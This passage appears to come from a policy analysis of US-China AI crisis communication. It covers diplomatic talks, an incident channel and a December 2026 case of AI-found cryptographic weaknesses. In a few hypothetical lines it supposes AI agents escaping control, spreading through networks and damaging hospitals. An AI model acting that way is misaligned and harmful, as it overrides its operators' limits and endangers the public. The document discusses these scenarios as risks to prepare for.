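| Who judges | CAISI, or the NSA for classified matters | Ministries and state-backed laboratories |
| Who decides | The president, advised by the Super Intelligence Force | The Party leadership |
| What is possible within days | Orders to federal systems and requests to nearly everyone else | Orders to companies and local network shutdowns |
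| Who calls the other side | A channel announced in September 2026 | The same channel |

China looks better prepared on paper for the first and fourth questions, but its record is a reason for caution. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it built a national system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. But when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials controlled what doctors reported, and the system failed to give early warning. A company that fears punishment for losing control of an AI agent might likewise withhold details from the report it has four hours to make.

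Neither government could recall a model once its weights were public. This limits Beijing more, because more of China's best models are open, but an American agency would be just as helpless against a harmful model running on thousands of private computers.

### What the two governments have told each other

The answer to the fifth question depends on a short diplomatic record. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology.

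On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the strongest item in the record because both governments' written accounts include the same commitment. It is still a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

After that, little happened for well over a year. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two governments held another AI dialogue around the time of Xi's visit to Washington that September, 28 months after Geneva. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts that dialogue with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

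| Meeting | What was written down | What was only said or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts | When to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear launch decisions, in both accounts | How either side would prove it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No signed agreement on AI | Leaders' discussion of guardrails |
| Washington, September 2026 | An American announcement of a dialogue and incident channel, and a Chinese account of joint work against misuse | What would count as an incident |
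| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's call to keep AI under human control | "Guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

The only item that directly answers the fifth question is the agreement from the September meeting, which CBS News reported under the headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In China's broader account, the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". This makes the channel's scope less clear, because Washington uses that name for all AI, while a Chinese official might expect a call only about a machine that nobody could control.

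The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how it would work.

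Bessent's version would be a large step beyond Lima if both governments meant it, because it covers every military use of AI rather than only nuclear launch. It might also go further than American policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean a person approves each shot. But "involved" is a weak word, because an officer who spends three seconds approving each target on a computer's list is still involved.

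### Reasons to expect little from talks

Beijing has repeatedly cut off contact with Washington when relations became tense. It cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials have often treated contact as a favour that depends on good behaviour, whereas American officials tend to see a hotline as a tool for crises.

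An average success rate would therefore overstate how useful the new channel is. As an invented example, suppose that relations are calm 90% of the time and that someone answers in time on 80% of calm days but only 20% of tense ones. The channel would work on 74% of days overall. But if three-quarters of dangerous AI incidents happened in tense periods, perhaps because more hackers and military units were active, it would work in only 35% of all dangerous incidents. Test calls in calm months would not reveal the problem.

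Even an answered call helps only if the side that answers believes the caller. If a rogue American AI agent damaged Chinese hospitals, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that the damage was an accident. If Beijing believed half of such explanations, the chance of a call helping would fall from 35% to about 18%. Sharing evidence would raise that chance, but the most convincing evidence might be the system's code or logs, which companies and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to hand over.

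The disputes over technology have also continued during the talks. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened controls on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. A government that believes its rival is using safety talks to slow it down will share as little as possible.

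These are good arguments against relying on talks but weak ones against having a channel, which takes very little effort. The sceptics' examples also suggest how to improve it. The two governments could agree in writing now not to suspend the channel over Taiwan or trade, though Beijing might still suspend it. They could also assign it to technical offices, whose staff can talk without a ceremony or a minister's permission.

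Washington and Beijing could also agree on simple contingency plans. For example, if AI agents were spreading through networks in both countries, each side could send the other the agents' known internet addresses and say which servers it was shutting down. Neither side would need to trust the other's long-term intentions, and each could check much of the information itself.

The Cold War hotline is a useful standard. The agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in June 1963 had an annex specifying the equipment and the cable's route, and operators tested the line constantly. An official checking the AI channel should ask which offices are on each end, who can translate technical terms in the middle of the night, what counts as an incident, and when somebody last sent a test message.

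### The cryptography case of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Most online security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together. If AI finds a shortcut for one of these problems, every system that relies on it becomes less secure at once.

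This was a real case of an alarming new capability, so it can be used to run through the checklist.

The companies learned first and say they told the US government "promptly". Outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also keeping their methods secret and have not named the algorithms. No outage or theft had occurred that would clearly have required a report under state law, so the warning seems to have depended on the companies' judgement and their relations with the government.

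The NSA seems to have done most of the judging. On December 2, three days before the companies spoke, it told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the faster switch the same day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

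Also on December 2, a joint statement by ONCD, NSA, and CISA (ONCD is the White House's cyber office) said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Many readers took the two statements as contradictory, but both can be true. The quantum-computing researcher Michele Mosca has a simple rule for when encrypted data is at risk:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years replacing the encryption will take, and *z* is how many years until an enemy can break it. Suppose replacement takes four years and an enemy needs six. A bank login has to stay secret for only a few minutes, so it is safe (0 + 4 is less than 6). A list of spies that must stay secret for ten years is not safe (10 + 4 is more than 6), because the enemy can record it now and read it later. The NSA's notice warned that adversaries were already collecting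 encrypted information for this purpose.

The public did not get that explanation in time. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Unrelated work on a theoretical attack against the newer cryptography, which Anthropic had published on November 30, added to the confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

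In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security specialist Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that independent cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to discuss them, and that NIST, the American standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because the same weakness could help it read foreign messages and help foreigners read American ones. NIST (2026) said in a statement on December 3 that it remained confident in its own standards, but the public had already been guessing for a day.

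### How Britain heard, and what changed within days

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Whitehouse also thought criminals would not be able to exploit the weakness.

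Washington has a working channel for sharing a dangerous finding with a close ally. It relies on decades of joint intelligence work, which the United States and China don't have.

The responses differed more than the assessments did. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. The gap may be partly because a software company controls most of its own systems, while a government has to wait for hospitals, power companies and equipment makers. According to the NSA's notice, some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, so the owner may have to replace the whole device.

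Everyone could act within days only because the replacement standards had been ready since 2024. In June 2026, Trump had signed an order to speed up the transition, and the NSA had announced measures under it before the December warning. About 70% of British internet traffic already used the newer protection. Preparing for quantum computers also helped against AI, which supports the earlier advice to favour measures that are useful in many futures. If the weakness had been in something with no replacement, officials would have had far less to recommend.

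### Who decided to keep it secret

The companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. It is much less clear who made the final decisions, or under what law.

On December 6, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. In the copy published by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed sources said the agency was considering further restrictions, which might require researchers to have security clearances and give the NSA a first look at important results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine who sees such work.

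The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). That doesn't settle whether the agency asked for pauses in this field. The companies' own statement is also a little awkward here, because it approvingly cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

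One of the sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. If the discovery prompted that pause, the government knew of the discovery at least a month before the public warning. A month of secrecy may have been reasonable, because it gave officials time to prepare advice without telling attackers where to look. But the episode also shows that an informal request can stop important research without any public rule, and that the public would learn of the request only from leaks. Informal requests help readiness while the companies cooperate, but relying on them would be a serious weakness if one company refused.

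### Whether anyone called Beijing

None of the official American, British or company statements mentions contact with China over the weaknesses. On December 3, China's state news agency relayed the public American warnings to Chinese readers in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (新华社, 2026). These sources can't show whether the incident channel worked, failed or was never used, because a confidential call would leave no public trace.

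Washington had an obvious reason not to call Beijing, since revealing which algorithms were weak would help Chinese intelligence read American messages until the switch was complete. But saying nothing was also risky. Chinese officials now know that American companies have found real weaknesses, that the NSA knows what they are, and that the NSA's job includes reading Chinese communications. China's own standard for public-key encryption, SM2, relies on elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics that many Western systems also use. If the unnamed weakness affected elliptic curves in general, Beijing might be exposed without knowing it. A prudent Chinese general would assume the worst and might stop trusting messages sent over affected networks, which would be dangerous if a crisis followed.

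A short message could have reduced that fear without revealing the secret. Washington might have said that the discovery was an unexpected result of testing, that it was advising everyone to adopt the published standards, and that Chinese systems would also be safer if they moved to post-quantum cryptography. Most of this was already public. Sending the message through the new channel would also have tested the channel while nobody was angry.

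Chinese public comment was fairly mild. Writing in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 胡 (2026) complained in *在密码安全的岔路口，别让AI“误入歧途* that the American decision to withhold details had fed rumours. But 胡 recognised that revealing too much could cause panic or help criminals, and called disclosure a question for governments and the international community to discuss. This suggests disclosure as a practical topic for the next round of talks, though one newspaper commentary isn't Chinese policy.

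The two countries may not have long to discuss it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models have already helped researchers find 63 weaknesses in proposed new Chinese security standards, 25 of them critical. A model from Z.AI contributed to 56. These were experimental designs, many of which were bound to have flaws, so they are much easier targets than cryptography in wide use. Still, if American models found weaknesses in October 2026 and Chinese models trail by about seven months, a Chinese model might find the same ones around May 2027. The delay could be longer, because the American models were unreleased and probably ahead of the ones used to measure the gap, or shorter, because researchers now know there is something to find.

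### What a harder case would test

The December case was easy. Nobody was under attack, so officials did not have to work out who was responsible, and they had weeks rather than minutes to respond. The companies wanted to help, and relations between Washington and Beijing were comparatively good, two weeks after a summit. The case is decent evidence that leading American companies will warn their government about a dangerous discovery and that the government can share it secretly with a close ally. It also exposed a fault in how agencies explain such a discovery to the public. It provides almost no evidence about how either government would behave if power stations were failing and ships were facing each other near Taiwan.

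It also tested only a discovery on the American side. Suppose Z.AI had found the weaknesses first. If Chinese officials treated them as product flaws, the company would have had two days to tell the industry ministry, and Chinese researchers could not have warned foreigners other than the makers of the affected products. Washington might have learned of the discovery from a spy, a published paper or the resulting damage. CAISI would have had no model to test, the White House Accord would not have applied, and the NSA could not have asked the researchers to pause. Of the items on the American checklist, only a Chinese official's willingness to pick up the phone would still have helped.
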